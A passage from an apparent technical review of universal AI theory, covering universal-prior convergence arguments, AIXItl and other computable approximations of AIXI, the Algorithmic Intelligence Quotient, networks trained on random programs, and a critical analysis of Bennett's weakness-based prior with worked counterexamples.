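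Defenders of the universal prior answer the objection that it depends on the choice of universal machine by saying that the predictions converge with more data, and the objection that it is uncomputable by saying that it can be approximated computably. In 2023 the philosopher Sven Neth argued that they can't give both answers. As Sterkenburg explains, two computable approximations need not converge to the same predictions, even when a computable process generates the data. By Putnam's argument, each approximation fails on some computable sequence, which a different approximation may predict well.

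Laplace's rule can illustrate this. Suppose a rival predictor gives half its weight to Laplace's rule and half to the hypothesis that the sequence is 101010…. After ten alternating bits, Laplace's rule gives the next bit a probability of 1/2 of being 1. It gave those ten bits a joint probability of 1/2,772, so the rival now gives a 1 a probability of more than 99.9%. As the alternation continues, the rival's probability for the correct next bit approaches 1, while the probability from Laplace's rule stays close to 1/2.

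Sterkenburg argues that even Laplace's rule counts as an approximation of a universal prior, because every computable method does for some reference machine. For example, a universal machine could run Laplace's rule when its program starts with 0, and run any other program only after a prefix of a million ones and a zero. A search through all programs of up to a million bits would then find only Laplace's rule. Dismissing this machine as unnatural requires an independent argument for a natural machine, and nobody has been able to supply one.

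The dilemma also applies to an agent that uses approximations only to find the ideal prior's predictions, and that keeps extending its search as data comes in without committing to any one approximation. If a program decides how fast to extend the search, the agent as a whole is still a computable predictor with its own diagonal sequence. Two such agents with different schedules or machines may also disagree permanently.

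Admitting only approximations that agree on which sequences are possible would restore convergence. But they would then all rule out some computable sequence in advance, so the prior would no longer be universal. Bennett's finite language restricts the hypotheses from the start. An advocate could also defend one machine without appealing to convergence, perhaps as a convention. That position is consistent, but it gives up the claim that the choice of machine doesn't matter.

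Neth's argument concerns prediction, where the appeal to convergence is strongest. That appeal cannot be made for AIXI, because two AIXIs with different priors can act differently forever even if each predicts its own future perfectly.

### The prior as a gold standard

Solomonoff wrote in 1997 that algorithmic probability could serve as "a kind of 'gold standard'" for systems that learn from data. Wyeth and Hutter later described AIXI as "intended" to be a formal gold standard for artificial general intelligence, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* suggests that its idealised agents could be a gold standard for learning among several agents.

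Sterkenburg compares this defence to "ideal epistemology", the study of standards of rationality that no real thinker can meet but that real thinkers can approach. Nobody has perfectly coherent beliefs, for example, but philosophers still use coherence to criticise beliefs. An obvious way to approach the universal prior is to limit the length and running time of the programs and then raise the limits.

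Sterkenburg doubts that the standard provides any guidance. If every computable method approximates some universal prior, describing the progress of machine learning as an approach to that ideal is uninformative. The advice to approximate the universal prior does not specify which of the infinitely many universal priors to approximate, or which approximations work better in the short term. Any approximation also loses the one property that made the ideal attractive, its reliability on every computable sequence. Sterkenburg thinks the only advice left is to include as many hypotheses as possible, and that it is more useful to examine the assumptions every real learning method has to make.

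This criticism is strongest when the machine is unspecified. On a fixed machine, "closer to the ideal" has a definite meaning, since raising the limits can only bring the estimate of M(x) nearer to its true value. But predictions are ratios of these estimates, so they can become less accurate before they improve, and nobody can calculate how high the limits must be for a given accuracy. Designers of practical approximations therefore have to choose the limits on other grounds, such as how well the program performs on the problems they care about.

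## Computable substitutes for AIXI and for its measure

Any program that imitates AIXI has to stop calculating at some point, so its designer must limit the length and running time of the programs it considers. Hutter first applied these limits to the environments. The agent would plan as AIXI does, but its mixture would include only environments that a program of at most l bits can compute in at most t steps. Hutter expected this agent to outperform any agent that searches exhaustively using just one of these environments as its model, but saw little practical value in that. In chess, for example, the agent would beat programs that search every possible line of play, but those programs play very badly in any reasonable amount of time.

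### AIXItl

Hutter's eventual proposal, AIXItl, limits the agent's own programs instead. Each candidate program outputs an action in every cycle, together with a claim, which is a number for the reward it can expect under the universal mixture if it stays in control. AIXItl then works as follows:

1. Write out every string of l_P bits and check whether it is a formal proof that some program never overstates its expected reward, whatever the history. Keep the programs that have such a proof.
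2. Discard the programs longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle, run every remaining program on the history for up to t steps. If a program has not answered by then, set its claim to 0.
4. Take the action that comes with the highest claim, receive the next percept, and return to step 3.

Without the proofs, a program could be selected by always claiming the maximum. True expected rewards aren't computable, but the universal mixture is lower semicomputable, so a program can run the approximation for a fixed time and claim only the reward it has found so far. With more time, these claims get arbitrarily close to AIXI's own value. Hutter leaves out the usual division by the probability of the history because it would spoil the lower bound. The divisor is the same for every program, so omitting it doesn't change which claim is highest. The claims still refer to a universal mixture, so AIXItl depends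 on a reference machine just as AIXI does.

AIXItl is maximal under a modified version of the intelligence order relation, which compares programs by their claimed expected rewards instead of their true ones. Program p ranks at least as high as program q if p's claim is at least as high as q's after every history. AIXItl always adopts the highest claim available, so it ranks at least as high as every program that meets the limits on length, time and proof.

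This is much weaker than AIXI's maximality. A program that acts brilliantly but can't justify a high claim ranks low. AIXItl can also lose reward by switching between programs. Suppose program A has a plan that earns nothing in this cycle and 0.8 in the next. It claims 0.8 now but only 0.05 in the next cycle, which is allowed because only overstatement disqualifies a program. If program B then claims 0.1, AIXItl switches to B and may earn only 0.1 after claiming 0.8, so it can fail the test it applies to its own candidates. Hutter recognised this difficulty and compared it to taking over another player's chess game halfway through.

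The running time per cycle is of order 2^l × t. For l = 100, about twelve characters of text, 2^l is about 1.3 × 10^30. If each program may run for a million steps, a computer that performs 10^18 steps per second would need about 40 billion years for one cycle. The search for proofs happens only once, but it takes time of order l_P² × 2^l_P. A proof about a program is typically much longer than the program, and even for proofs of 1,000 bits there are about 10^301 strings to check.

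AIXItl thus outperforms programs limited to t steps per cycle by using far more than t steps. Hutter would have preferred an agent that needs only t steps and is at least as intelligent as any other program with that limit, but he suspected that no such agent exists.

In one of Hutter's examples, AIXI is given a public key and a message encrypted with it. AIXI can easily learn to decrypt the message because it ignores computation time, and a short program can find the key's prime factors, however slowly. AIXItl could do this only if its one-off search ran long enough to factor the key, and Hutter accepts that no practical amount of time would be enough.

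*Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018) again limits the environments, using a model of computation in which every program terminates, so the value of each action can be computed to any number of digits. Random real numbers in the construction ensure that, with probability one, no two actions have exactly the same value, so the agent can always find the best one. The model of computation cannot be universal, because no program can list exactly the programs that always terminate.

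### A table for the first k cycles

Computable policies can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's Legg–Hutter score. Leike and Hutter prove that for any policy and any margin ε > 0, some computable policy scores within ε of it. As with the dogmatic prior, discounting makes the rewards after some cycle k too small to change the score by more than ε. The computable policy can therefore look up the original policy's actions in a table for the first k cycles and then repeat any fixed action.

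With a discount factor of 0.95 and a margin of 0.01, k is again 90. With only four possible percepts per cycle, the table needs an entry for every sequence of up to 89 percepts, or about 5 × 10^53 entries, which is thousands of times the number of atoms in the Earth. A margin of 0.1 reduces k to 45 and the table to about 4 × 10^26 entries.

Besides the table's size, another obstacle is that its entries are AIXI's actions, which no general procedure can calculate. The proof shows only that a suitable table exists. A program could instead search for a good table, because the score of any table can be approximated from below. It would go through all tables, keep improving its lower bounds on their scores, and keep the table with the highest bound so far. That table's score would approach the maximum, but the program could never determine how close it was. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge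 that algorithms can approximate AIXI from below and improve with more computing power, but warn that brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources for steady gains in intelligence.

### Monte Carlo AIXI

In 2011, Joel Veness and colleagues built Monte Carlo AIXI, a practical version of AIXI that replaces both of its uncomputable parts. It predicts using context tree weighting, which efficiently mixes a large family of models that each predict the next bit from a limited number of preceding bits. It plans by sampling possible futures at random and concentrating on the promising ones, instead of working through them all.

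The models cover roughly the laws Carnap wanted to admit, in which the next symbol depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. They do not include Putnam's law about prime-numbered positions. The agent is therefore not universal, however long it runs, unless its designers enlarge the family of models.

Kim and Lee used it as the benchmark for a computable version of AIQI, their agent that predicts the total reward following each action without modelling the environment. Both agents used context tree weighting with the same depth and planning horizon. AIQI did better in every experiment on a restricted computing budget. The comparison gives little evidence of how far either agent is from AIXI, since each considers only a small part of AIXI's class of environments.

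### The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient

When Legg and Hutter published their measure in 2007, they noted that a workable test still had to be constructed. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built one, which they called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient. It draws programs at random, runs each as an environment, lets the agent interact with it, and averages the rewards:

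estimated score = (1/N) × Σ_i (reward in the environment of program p_i).

The formula has no weights because random sampling already favours short programs. Sampling also avoids calculating the complexity of any environment. An earlier test that calculated complexity had to run more than two trillion programs to find the complexity of a single 15-symbol program.

The reference machine is BF, a minimal programming language with eight instructions, such as "move right", "add one" and "read input". Legg and Veness added an instruction that writes a random symbol. In each cycle the program reads the agent's actions from its input, then writes one symbol for the reward, on a scale from −100 to +100, and a second for the observation. One simple program copies the agent's action to the output, so the reward depends only on that action.

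Each program also starts with a bit that determines whether the sign of all rewards is reversed, so an agent that acts at random has an expected score of zero. To deal with programs that never halt, the test discards any program that takes more than 1,000 steps in a cycle. About 90% of programs stay within the limit. The test doesn't discount rewards, and it runs each environment for a fixed number of cycles.

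Legg and Veness tested six kinds of agent. In the longest runs, of 100,000 cycles, they ranked as follows, from lowest to highest:

| Agent | How it chooses actions |
|---|---|
| Random | Uniformly at random, with a score of zero |
| Freq | Usually takes the action with the best average reward, ignoring observations |
| Q(0) | Learns the value of each action in each situation |
| Q(λ) | Does the same, but also passes credit back to earlier steps |
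| HLQ(λ) | Like Q(λ), but adjusts its own learning rate |
| Monte Carlo AIXI | Predicts with context trees and plans by sampling futures |

This is the order they expected. In shorter runs all the learning agents scored lower, and Monte Carlo AIXI no longer ranked first because it learns slowly. The other agents kept their order. Giving Monte Carlo AIXI more planning time consistently raised its score. Letting its predictions depend on more than the eight preceding bits seemed to make no difference, though the error margins were too wide to be sure.

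On this machine, the score doesn't come only from trivial tasks, which also bears on Alexander's complaint that the measure favours success in simple environments. Almost 40% of the sampled programs had ten symbols or fewer, but a significant share had twenty or more. Legg and Veness found programs with fewer than five symbols uninteresting, and by thirty symbols they found many environments "quite incomprehensible".

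Legg and Veness called the dependence on the reference machine perhaps the most worrying problem with the measure. To test it, they varied the number of symbols on the tape from 2 to 20, swapped the order of reward and observation, used more symbols for each observation, and raised the limit on computation. The results stayed qualitatively the same. But these machines are all closely related, and they accept that the machines provide only "one data point". They expected a machine resembling the programming language Lisp to favour agents that are good with lists, and one resembling Prolog to favour agents that are good with logical rules. The priors Leike and Hutter constructed in 2015 are far more adversarial than any of these variations.

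The test showed that one can estimate a version of the measure and get sensible results for simple learners. It did not become the standard way to place modern systems on the scale, and even Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg, define their levels by comparison with people. Researchers have since also run random programs on a BF-like machine to generate training data.

### Networks trained on random programs

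Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, generated sequences by running random programs and trained neural networks to predict each next symbol. If programs are sampled with the probabilities of the universal prior, the predictor with the lowest average logarithmic loss is Solomonoff's mixture. In practice they had to limit the programs' length, running time and output, which gives a computable version of the prior. The heavy computation happens during training, so the trained network can predict without searching through programs.

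They proved that this procedure converges to Solomonoff's predictor as the limits and the amount of data grow, if the network can represent the right predictions and training finds them. They call these assumptions "unrealistic". In the experiments, larger networks did better, and large transformers (the architecture behind most language models) transferred what they had learned to other tasks. The largest networks matched context tree weighting on sequences for which it is the best possible predictor.

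*Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (2024) reports that the transformers often learned best on sequences up to the training length but became the worst of all the models on longer ones. It suggests that their position encoding may be the cause, since the training sequences had no positions after the 256th.

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) objects that such training doesn't put a Solomonoff mixture into the learner. It argues that the process that generates the programs supplies the structure, and that more computing power only solves the same fixed prediction problem more accurately. The paper is right about where the prior comes from. But the mixture is still the best solution to that problem, so it is reasonable to ask how closely a network approximates it.

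*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* shows that a network can be very close to the mixture on average and still fail badly in particular environments. Suppose a network predicts perfectly except after one opening sequence, which has probability 2^−20 (about one in a million) under the mixture. After that opening, it treats the next 10,485 bits as coin tosses. This adds at most 0.01 bits to its average loss over a whole sequence, which would be hard to notice in training. But in a deterministic environment that always begins with this opening, the network makes 10,485 useless predictions in a row. In general, the extra error in an environment can be as large as the average excess loss divided by the environment's prior weight, so it can grow exponentially with the environment's complexity, whereas an exact mixture's error grows only in proportion to complexity.

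The same paper shows that the damage is limited if no environment is much more common in use than it was in training. So if an important kind of task is rare in the training data, generating more examples of it helps.

The choice of which programs to sample matters a great deal in practice. Grau-Moya and colleagues increased the yield of "interesting" programs 137-fold by drawing instructions non-uniformly. They also gave their own proof that better sampling amounts to choosing a different reference machine, a result similar to Sterkenburg's on biased coins.

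Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, let a second network, the generator, make that choice. It writes programs in a BF-like language, and a learner trains on their output. The generator earns more reward when training on a program's output moves the learner further in the direction of the learner's recent progress. Rewarding difficulty alone would not work, because a program can make any sequence harder to predict by inserting random symbols.

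The learner's predictions of text, images and music improved steadily with more computing power, although neither it nor the generator trained on natural data. A learner trained on programs from a fixed universal prior improved far more slowly. The generator produced a program for the Fibonacci sequence (with each number reduced to a single byte) by round 512, while 164 million programs drawn from the fixed prior contained none. Training on artificial grammars still gave better results for text and code, so a prior suited to the subject can beat one meant to be universal. All the models were tiny by current standards, with fewer than 25 million parameters. Cowsik and colleagues used some natural text and DNA to choose training settings, so the experiment wasn't completely free of natural data.

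Time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces a string within a time limit. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) explains how estimating it efficiently would, in theory, make Solomonoff-style prediction efficient too.

These networks only predict, so approximating AIXI with one would also require a way to plan. Genewein and colleagues suggest that large language models combined with explicit search and planning may roughly follow AIXI's approach, but they leave open how closely. They also concede that universal AI theory has not been the main driver of modern AI, and that practical, scalable algorithms derived from it remain "elusive".

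## Bennett's prior over statements in a finite language

The computable agents described so far approximate a prior that no program can compute. Bennett replaces that prior with one over a finite list of hypotheses, which a program can go through in full. In *Computable Artificial General Intelligence*, Bennett (2022) attributes AIXI's two main problems, incomputability and dependence on a reference machine, to the separation of the mind from the world it acts in. AIXI's hypotheses are programs, which need a machine to interpret them. Bennett therefore removes the interpreter and builds hypotheses directly out of facts about reality.

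### States, facts and statements

*The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest* (Bennett, 2023) starts with a set of states. A state is reality at one point, such as a moment in time, and the theory assumes nothing about what is inside it. A fact, which Bennett calls a "declarative program", is anything that is either true or false in each state. *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (Bennett, 2024) equivalently defines a fact as the set of states in which it is true.

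A staircase lamp has a switch at each end. Someone at one end can see whether the nearby switch is up or down and whether the lamp is lit or dark. The other switch is out of sight and can be in either position, so all four combinations can occur. These combinations are the four states, and the facts of interest are "up", "down", "lit" and "dark".

A vocabulary is a finite set of facts. A statement is any subset of the vocabulary whose members are all true together in at least one state, and the set of all statements is the implementable language. The lamp's vocabulary has 16 subsets, but only nine are statements:

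- the empty statement, which contains no facts;
- {up}, {down}, {lit} and {dark};
- {up, lit}, {up, dark}, {down, lit} and {down, dark}.

The other seven contain a contradiction, such as "up" together with "down". The empty statement qualifies because it contains nothing that could be false.

A statement joins its facts with "and". The language has no separate symbols for "or" and "not", but a single fact can express a condition that would otherwise need them. For example, "the lamp is lit exactly when the switch is up" is true in two of the four states, so it is a fact, and someone could add it to the vocabulary.

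The extension of a statement is the set of all statements that contain it, including the statement itself. For {lit}, these are {lit}, {up, lit} and {down, lit}. The weakness of a statement is the number of statements in its extension, so {lit} has a weakness of 3 and {up, lit} has a weakness of 1. The empty statement has a weakness of 9, because every statement contains it. As in logic, a weaker statement rules out less. Bennett (2026) renames weakness "freedom" in *Why the Third Axis Is Freedom*, explaining that people hated the old name.

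A statement's description length is the number of facts in it, so {lit} has length 1 and {up, lit} has length 2. Adding a fact to a statement always makes it longer and less weak. But two statements of the same length can differ in weakness, because some facts are compatible with more of the vocabulary than others.

### Tasks and the hypotheses that fit them

A task consists of a set of situations and the decisions that count as correct in them. A situation is a statement that may describe the world incompletely. The possible decisions in a situation are the statements in its extension, which are all the ways of filling in the description.

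A hypothesis is also a statement. It fits a task, and Bennett then calls it a model of the task, if the possible decisions that contain it are exactly the correct ones. With h for the hypothesis, S for the situations and D for the correct decisions, the condition is

(extension of S) ∩ (extension of h) = D,

where the extension of S combines the extensions of all the situations in S.

Suppose the only situation is {up} and the only correct decision is {up, lit}. The possible decisions are {up}, {up, lit} and {up, dark}. The hypotheses {lit} and {up, lit} are models, because {up, lit} is the only possible decision that contains either of them. The hypothesis {up} and the empty statement are not models, because all three decisions contain them. An agent uses a hypothesis by selecting any possible decision that contains it, and if the hypothesis is a model, every such decision is correct.

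This setting has no rewards and no sequence of separate actions. Bennett assumes a threshold above which a decision is "good enough", and counts every other decision as wrong. A single decision can still encode a long plan. In the chess example from the 2023 paper, a situation is a position on the board, and a decision is a sequence of moves by both players, which is correct if it ends in victory for the player making the decision. The hypotheses in AIXI's mixture are environments that predict what the agent will observe, whereas Bennett's hypotheses are models that only have to separate correct decisions from incorrect ones.

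Bennett's later papers use the terms "inputs" for situations, "outputs" for decisions and "correct policies" for models. A policy in that sense is a statement, not a rule that maps histories to actions.

Learning means moving from a smaller task to a larger one. Task α is a child of task ω, and ω a parent of α, if ω includes all of α's correct decisions, all of its situations, and at least one more situation. The learner knows the child completely and knows that the parent exists, but doesn't know what the parent contains. It chooses a model of the child by some score, which Bennett calls a "proxy for intelligence". The chosen model generalises if it is also a model of the parent.

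Suppose the parent task is to have the lamp lit whichever way the switch points. It adds the situation {down} and the correct decision {down, lit}. The hypotheses {lit} and {up, lit} fit the child task equally well, but only the weaker one, {lit}, generalises to the parent, meaning that it is a model of that task too. The hypothesis {up, lit} is not a model of the parent because no possible decision in the situation {down} contains it.

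Some tasks have no model. If the lamp should be lit when the switch is up and dark when it is down, a model would have to be part of both {up, lit} and {down, dark}. These sets have no fact in common, so only the empty statement is part of both, and it allows too much. Adding the fact "the lamp is lit exactly when the switch is up" would let the language express the rule, so what an agent can learn depends on its vocabulary.

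### The formula

Bennett assumes that all tasks in the language are equally likely, and gives each statement h the value

p(h) = 2^w(h) / 2^|L|,

where w(h) is the weakness of h and |L| is the number of statements in the language. The paper presents p(h) as the probability that h generalises to an arbitrary task. Whether the formula follows from the assumption of equally likely tasks is a separate question.

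The smallest interesting case has two facts that can be true together, such as a = "it is raining" and b = "it is Tuesday". The language has four statements, so the denominator is 2^4 = 16.

| Statement | Extension | Weakness | Value | Normalised value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | All four statements | 4 | 16/16 = 1 | 8/13 |
| {a} | {a}, {a, b} | 2 | 4/16 = 1/4 | 2/13 |
| {b} | {b}, {a, b} | 2 | 4/16 = 1/4 | 2/13 |
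| {a, b} | {a, b} | 1 | 2/16 = 1/8 | 1/13 |

The empty statement always gets the highest value. Bennett explains that, without any information, the best hypothesis is one that assumes nothing, since any assertion might contradict the environment.

Each value can be read as the probability that a hypothesis succeeds on a random future task. We toss a fair coin for each statement in the language, and heads means that the task requires that statement as a decision. A hypothesis succeeds if its extension contains every required statement. {a} succeeds only if the coins for {b} and the empty statement both land tails, which has probability 1/4. {a, b} needs three tails, so it succeeds with probability 1/8. The empty statement always succeeds. There are 2^|L| equally likely sets of required statements, and h succeeds for 2^w(h) of them, which gives Bennett's formula.

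Surviving is a weaker requirement than being a model, because a hypothesis survives if it permits everything demanded, even if it also permits wrong decisions. The empty statement does this in the lamp task. In *Why the Third Axis Is Freedom*, Bennett uses a similar rule of random demands for a different language and notes that it "does not penalise extra unseen outputs".

### Values that don't add up to one

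The 2022 and 2023 papers both describe p as a probability distribution. The justification, given in a footnote, is that for any statement, the values of all the statements in a mutually exclusive set containing it add up to one. The footnote defines two statements as mutually exclusive if neither contains the other.

The language of two facts is a counterexample. {a} and {b} are mutually exclusive by this definition, and no other statement can be added to the pair, because the empty statement is part of both and {a, b} contains both. Their values total 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. The statement {a, b} is comparable with every other statement, so it forms a set on its own, and its value is 1/8. The empty statement also forms a set on its own, and this is the only set with a total of one.

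The definition is unusual, since {a} and {b} are both true on a rainy Tuesday. The claim also fails for statements that do contradict each other. In the lamp language, exactly one of {up} and {down} is true in each state. Each statement has a weakness of 3 and a value of 2^3 / 2^9 = 1/64, so their values sum to 1/32.

The claim fails for every set except the one containing only the empty statement. If any other set has k members, the extension of each member leaves out the other k − 1 members and the empty statement, so each member's weakness is at most |L| − k. Each value is therefore at most 2^−k, and the total is at most k × 2^−k, which is never more than 1/2.

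The values are chances of success, and they don't have to add up to one because several hypotheses can succeed together, just as several students can pass the same exam. In the game with coins, {a} and {b} both survive if the only statement demanded is {a, b} or if no statement is demanded. These two cases have a combined probability of 1/8, so the chance that at least one of the hypotheses survives is 1/4 + 1/4 − 1/8 = 3/8.

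Anyone who wants a probability distribution over hypotheses can divide each value by the total for the whole language:

q(h) = 2^w(h) / Σ 2^w(h′),

where the sum runs over every statement h′. The factor 2^|L| cancels. In the example the four values add up to 13/8, and dividing by that gives the last column of the table. Normalising keeps the order of the hypotheses and the ratios between them, but it changes what the numbers mean. They become shares of belief among rivals, as if exactly one statement were the right one, although a task in this formalism can have several models.

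The normalised prior gives most of its weight to the empty statement, whose share is 62% with two compatible facts, 81% with three, 98% with four and more than 99.99% with five. In a language of ten compatible facts, adding one fact to the empty statement divides its value by 2^512, whereas one extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight under AIXI's prior.

This matters less once the agent knows a task, because it can discard every statement that is not a model. In the first lamp task, {lit} and {up, lit} remain. Their values are in the ratio 2^3 to 2^1, so their shares are 4/5 and 1/5. Bennett's learner doesn't use these shares, because it picks a hypothesis of maximum weakness, whereas AIXI averages over all its hypotheses. The mistake about sums therefore doesn't affect Bennett's selection rule, but anyone averaging the hypotheses' predictions would have to normalise the values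 first.

### Computable but expensive

A vocabulary of n facts has 2^n subsets, so the language has at most 2^n statements. A program can list them, count the extension of each and calculate p exactly, whereas no program can calculate the universal prior exactly.

Bennett infers that the prior is computable because the vocabulary is finite. This is correct for any one vocabulary, since some program prints the finite table of values. But constructing the table requires knowing which facts can be true together. Suppose the states are the moments 1, 2, 3 and so on, and one fact is "this program has halted by now". Anyone can check this fact at any given moment. But the set {this program has halted by now} is a statement only if the program halts at some point, so a general method for building languages would solve the halting problem. This problem does not arise if there are finitely many states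 and a program can check each fact in each state.

The facts in a vocabulary represent the machinery that an agent thinks and acts with, including its sensors and memory. Bennett argues that physical limits keep this machinery, and therefore the vocabulary, finite. *How to Build Conscious Machines* (Bennett, 2025) appeals to the Bekenstein bound, a limit on how much information a bounded physical system can contain. *Why Is Anything Conscious?* (Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica, 2024) takes it as an axiom that everything in the environment extends through space, and concludes that a body has a finite vocabulary. Neither argument requires the universe to be finite.

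A finite language can still have far too many statements to list. If all n facts are compatible, there are 2^n statements, which is 1,024 for ten facts and about a million for twenty. For a hundred facts there are about 1.3 × 10^30, and a computer listing 10^18 statements per second would need about 40,000 years. The denominator of the formula, 2^(2^n), grows even faster and has 309 digits for ten facts. An agent that only needs to find the weakest hypothesis can compare weaknesses without computing the denominator.

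In some languages, we can calculate a statement's weakness without listing the statements it counts. If all n facts are compatible, a statement of k facts has a weakness of 2^(n−k), because each of the other facts can be included or left out. *Why the Third Axis Is Freedom* has a less trivial example. Its facts have the form "output y never occurs in context c", and they are compatible as long as every context keeps at least one output. If a statement leaves three possible outputs in a context, its extensions can leave any of the seven non-empty subsets of those outputs, including the full set. With ten such contexts, the weakness is 7^10, or 282,475,249.

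No known method counts the statements quickly in every language. If the vocabulary has an irregular pattern of incompatible pairs, counting the statements amounts to counting the sets of points in a network that contain no connected pair, a standard hard counting problem. Bennett's prior is computable in a sense that AIXI's is not, but an agent with a rich vocabulary may still have to approximate it.

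### "In the very limited sense"

The 2022 paper calls the prior universal because it assigns a probability to every conceivable hypothesis, where the language determines what is conceivable. In the 2023 version, Bennett calls it universal only "in the very limited sense" that it assigns these probabilities, and acknowledges that some readers may object to the word because the vocabulary is finite.

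They would have a point. AIXI's class contains infinitely many environments, including every computable one, while Bennett's contains whatever a chosen set of facts can express. Any list of positive numbers would cover the same hypotheses, so coverage alone gives no reason to favour weak statements. (*Is Complexity an Illusion?* does claim that its axioms about states hold in "every conceivable environment". That claim concerns the states, and doesn't extend to what a particular vocabulary can express about them.)

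In a 2022 footnote, Bennett answers the objection by saying that p remains a valid prior for an infinite vocabulary, though not a useful one. The formula doesn't support this. With infinitely many compatible facts, the extensions of {a} and {a, b} are infinite and equal in size, and the formula divides one infinite number by another. For continuous languages, *Why the Third Axis Is Freedom* replaces the count with a measure, a rule that assigns sizes to sets of statements, but this measure must also be chosen.

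Bennett also compares the prior with Hutter's intelligence order relation, on the grounds that neither uses parameters or makes specific assumptions about the task. Hutter describes AIXI similarly in *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, calling the theory "parameter-free" and placing the agent in an "arbitrary unknown environment". But the order relation depends on a reference machine, and the 2023 paper defines weakness as a function "parameterized by a choice of" vocabulary. The prior and the order relation are alike only in that neither requires the user to specify in advance which task the agent will face.

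Another difference is that Bennett's prior gives a number to each hypothesis, while Hutter's relation ranks policies by the reward they can expect after every history. The prior is more like the weight 2^−K(ν) that AIXI gives to an environment ν before seeing any data. However, the 2022 paper compares agents by the models they choose for a task, so a score for models also ranks the agents that adopt them. By that standard, an agent that learns {lit} from the first lamp task scores 1/64, and one that learns {up, lit} scores 1/256.

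## Whether the weakest hypothesis is the best choice

Bennett's learner picks the weakest hypothesis that fits the task it knows. Bennett defends this choice with a theorem, arguing that, if all tasks are equally likely, it is both necessary and sufficient to maximise the chance of generalising to a larger task. The accompanying maxim, "Bennett's Razor", is that explanations should be "no more specific than necessary".

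In 2022 Bennett used an earlier version of this theorem to define an artificial general intelligence as "an agent which always selects the weakest models". Bennett also put the claim in terms closer to AIXI's, with an agent that receives one more example at each step and earns a reward of 1 per step once its hypothesis fits the whole task. The agent that generalises soonest therefore earns the most, and by the theorem that is the agent that maximises weakness.

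Bennett defends the assumption that all tasks are equally likely. *Is Complexity an Illusion?* argues that the environment makes only one kind of value judgement, between what exists and what doesn't, and is otherwise impartial between goals. The 2025 thesis calls any other distribution an unnecessary assumption. But equal weighting depends on what one counts, and the theorem depends on this too.

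### The two proofs

The learner knows a child task completely and has to choose among the hypotheses that fit it. Call a statement "outside" if it isn't a possible decision in any situation of the child task. The proof of sufficiency then has three steps:

1. Within the child task, every fitting hypothesis permits exactly the correct decisions. Fitting hypotheses can therefore differ in weakness only through the outside statements they permit, and a weaker one permits more of them.
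2. If there are n outside statements, the larger task could add any of 2^n sets of them as correct decisions. A hypothesis that permits k outside statements permits every member of 2^k of these sets.
3. The probability of generalising is therefore 2^k / 2^n, which is highest for the weakest hypothesis.

In the first lamp task, where the only known situation is {up}, three of the nine statements are possible decisions and six are not. The hypothesis {lit} permits two of those six, {lit} and {down, lit}, while the hypothesis {up, lit} permits none. The formula gives the hypothesis {lit} a probability of 4/64 and {up, lit} a probability of 1/64.

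The first step is sound. The second is flawed because it counts a hypothesis as a success whenever it permits everything the larger task requires, but a model of that task must also permit no wrong decisions.

The proof of necessity starts from the fact that a hypothesis must permit all the correct decisions to fit a task, so its extension must be at least as large as the set of correct decisions. Bennett adds that the weakest hypothesis is the most likely to have a large enough extension, and concludes that one has to choose it. But a large enough extension isn't sufficient for success. The empty statement has the largest extension in the lamp language and fits neither lamp task. If the formula in the first proof were correct, necessity would follow directly, since any stronger hypothesis would have a lower probability.

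### Permitting a decision and getting the task right

Suppose the learner knows that the lamp should be lit when the switch is up, but not what should happen when the switch is down. To keep the example small, we count only complete descriptions of the switch and the lamp. With the switch down, the possible decisions are lit and dark, and the larger task may count neither, one or both as correct, which makes four possible larger tasks. With a suitable vocabulary, the learner can choose among four rules that all fit what it knows.

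| Rule | Permits with the switch down | Larger tasks it fits exactly | Larger tasks whose correct decisions it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The switch is up and the lamp is lit | Nothing | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| The lamp is lit | Lit | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| The lamp is lit exactly when the switch is up | Dark | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| The switch is down or the lamp is lit | Lit or dark | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

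The weakest rule wins easily in the last column, which uses Bennett's formula, but all four rules tie in the column before it, which follows the stated definition.

The difference matters when an agent has to act, because the agent may select any decision its hypothesis permits. If the owner wants the lamp lit at all times, an agent following the weakest hypothesis may leave it dark whenever the switch is down, because that hypothesis permits the lamp to be either lit or dark then.

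### Counting every task

The tie holds in general. For any given set of situations, a hypothesis permits one particular set of decisions, and it fits a task with those situations only if that set is exactly the set of correct decisions. Each hypothesis therefore fits one task for each set of situations, so all hypotheses fit the same number of tasks. This argument and the counts below were worked out from the definitions for this report, and Bennett does not report them.

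The earlier language of two compatible facts, a and b, has four statements. In Bennett's notation, the situations are a proper subset of the language, so there are 15 possible sets of situations, including the empty set. A task also has a set of correct decisions, which can be any subset of the possible decisions.

| Situations | Sets of situations | Possible decisions | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
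| Include the empty statement | 7 | 4 | 7 × 16 = 112 |
| Include {a} and {b}, but not the empty statement | 2 | 3 | 2 × 8 = 16 |
| Include just one of {a} and {b}, and not the empty statement | 4 | 2 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| Only {a, b} | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 15 | | 147 |

Each of the four statements fits 15 of the 147 tasks, or about 10%. Bennett's formula instead gives the empty statement eight times the value of {a, b}. If the whole language is admitted as a set of situations, each statement fits 16 of 163 tasks.

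The hypotheses still tie when a child task is known. For each larger set of situations, a hypothesis that fits the child fits exactly one parent, because the decisions it permits there include the child's correct ones. The original lamp language has 254 ways to enlarge the set {up} without using the whole language, so {lit} and {up, lit} each generalise to 254 parents. The weaker hypothesis, {lit}, generalises to the parent in which the lamp should always be lit, but {up, lit} generalises to a different parent that {lit} does not.

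Assuming that some hypothesis fits the larger task, as Bennett does in the thesis, does not help either. In the two-fact language, this assumption removes the 101 tasks that no hypothesis fits, and each statement then fits 15 of the remaining 46.

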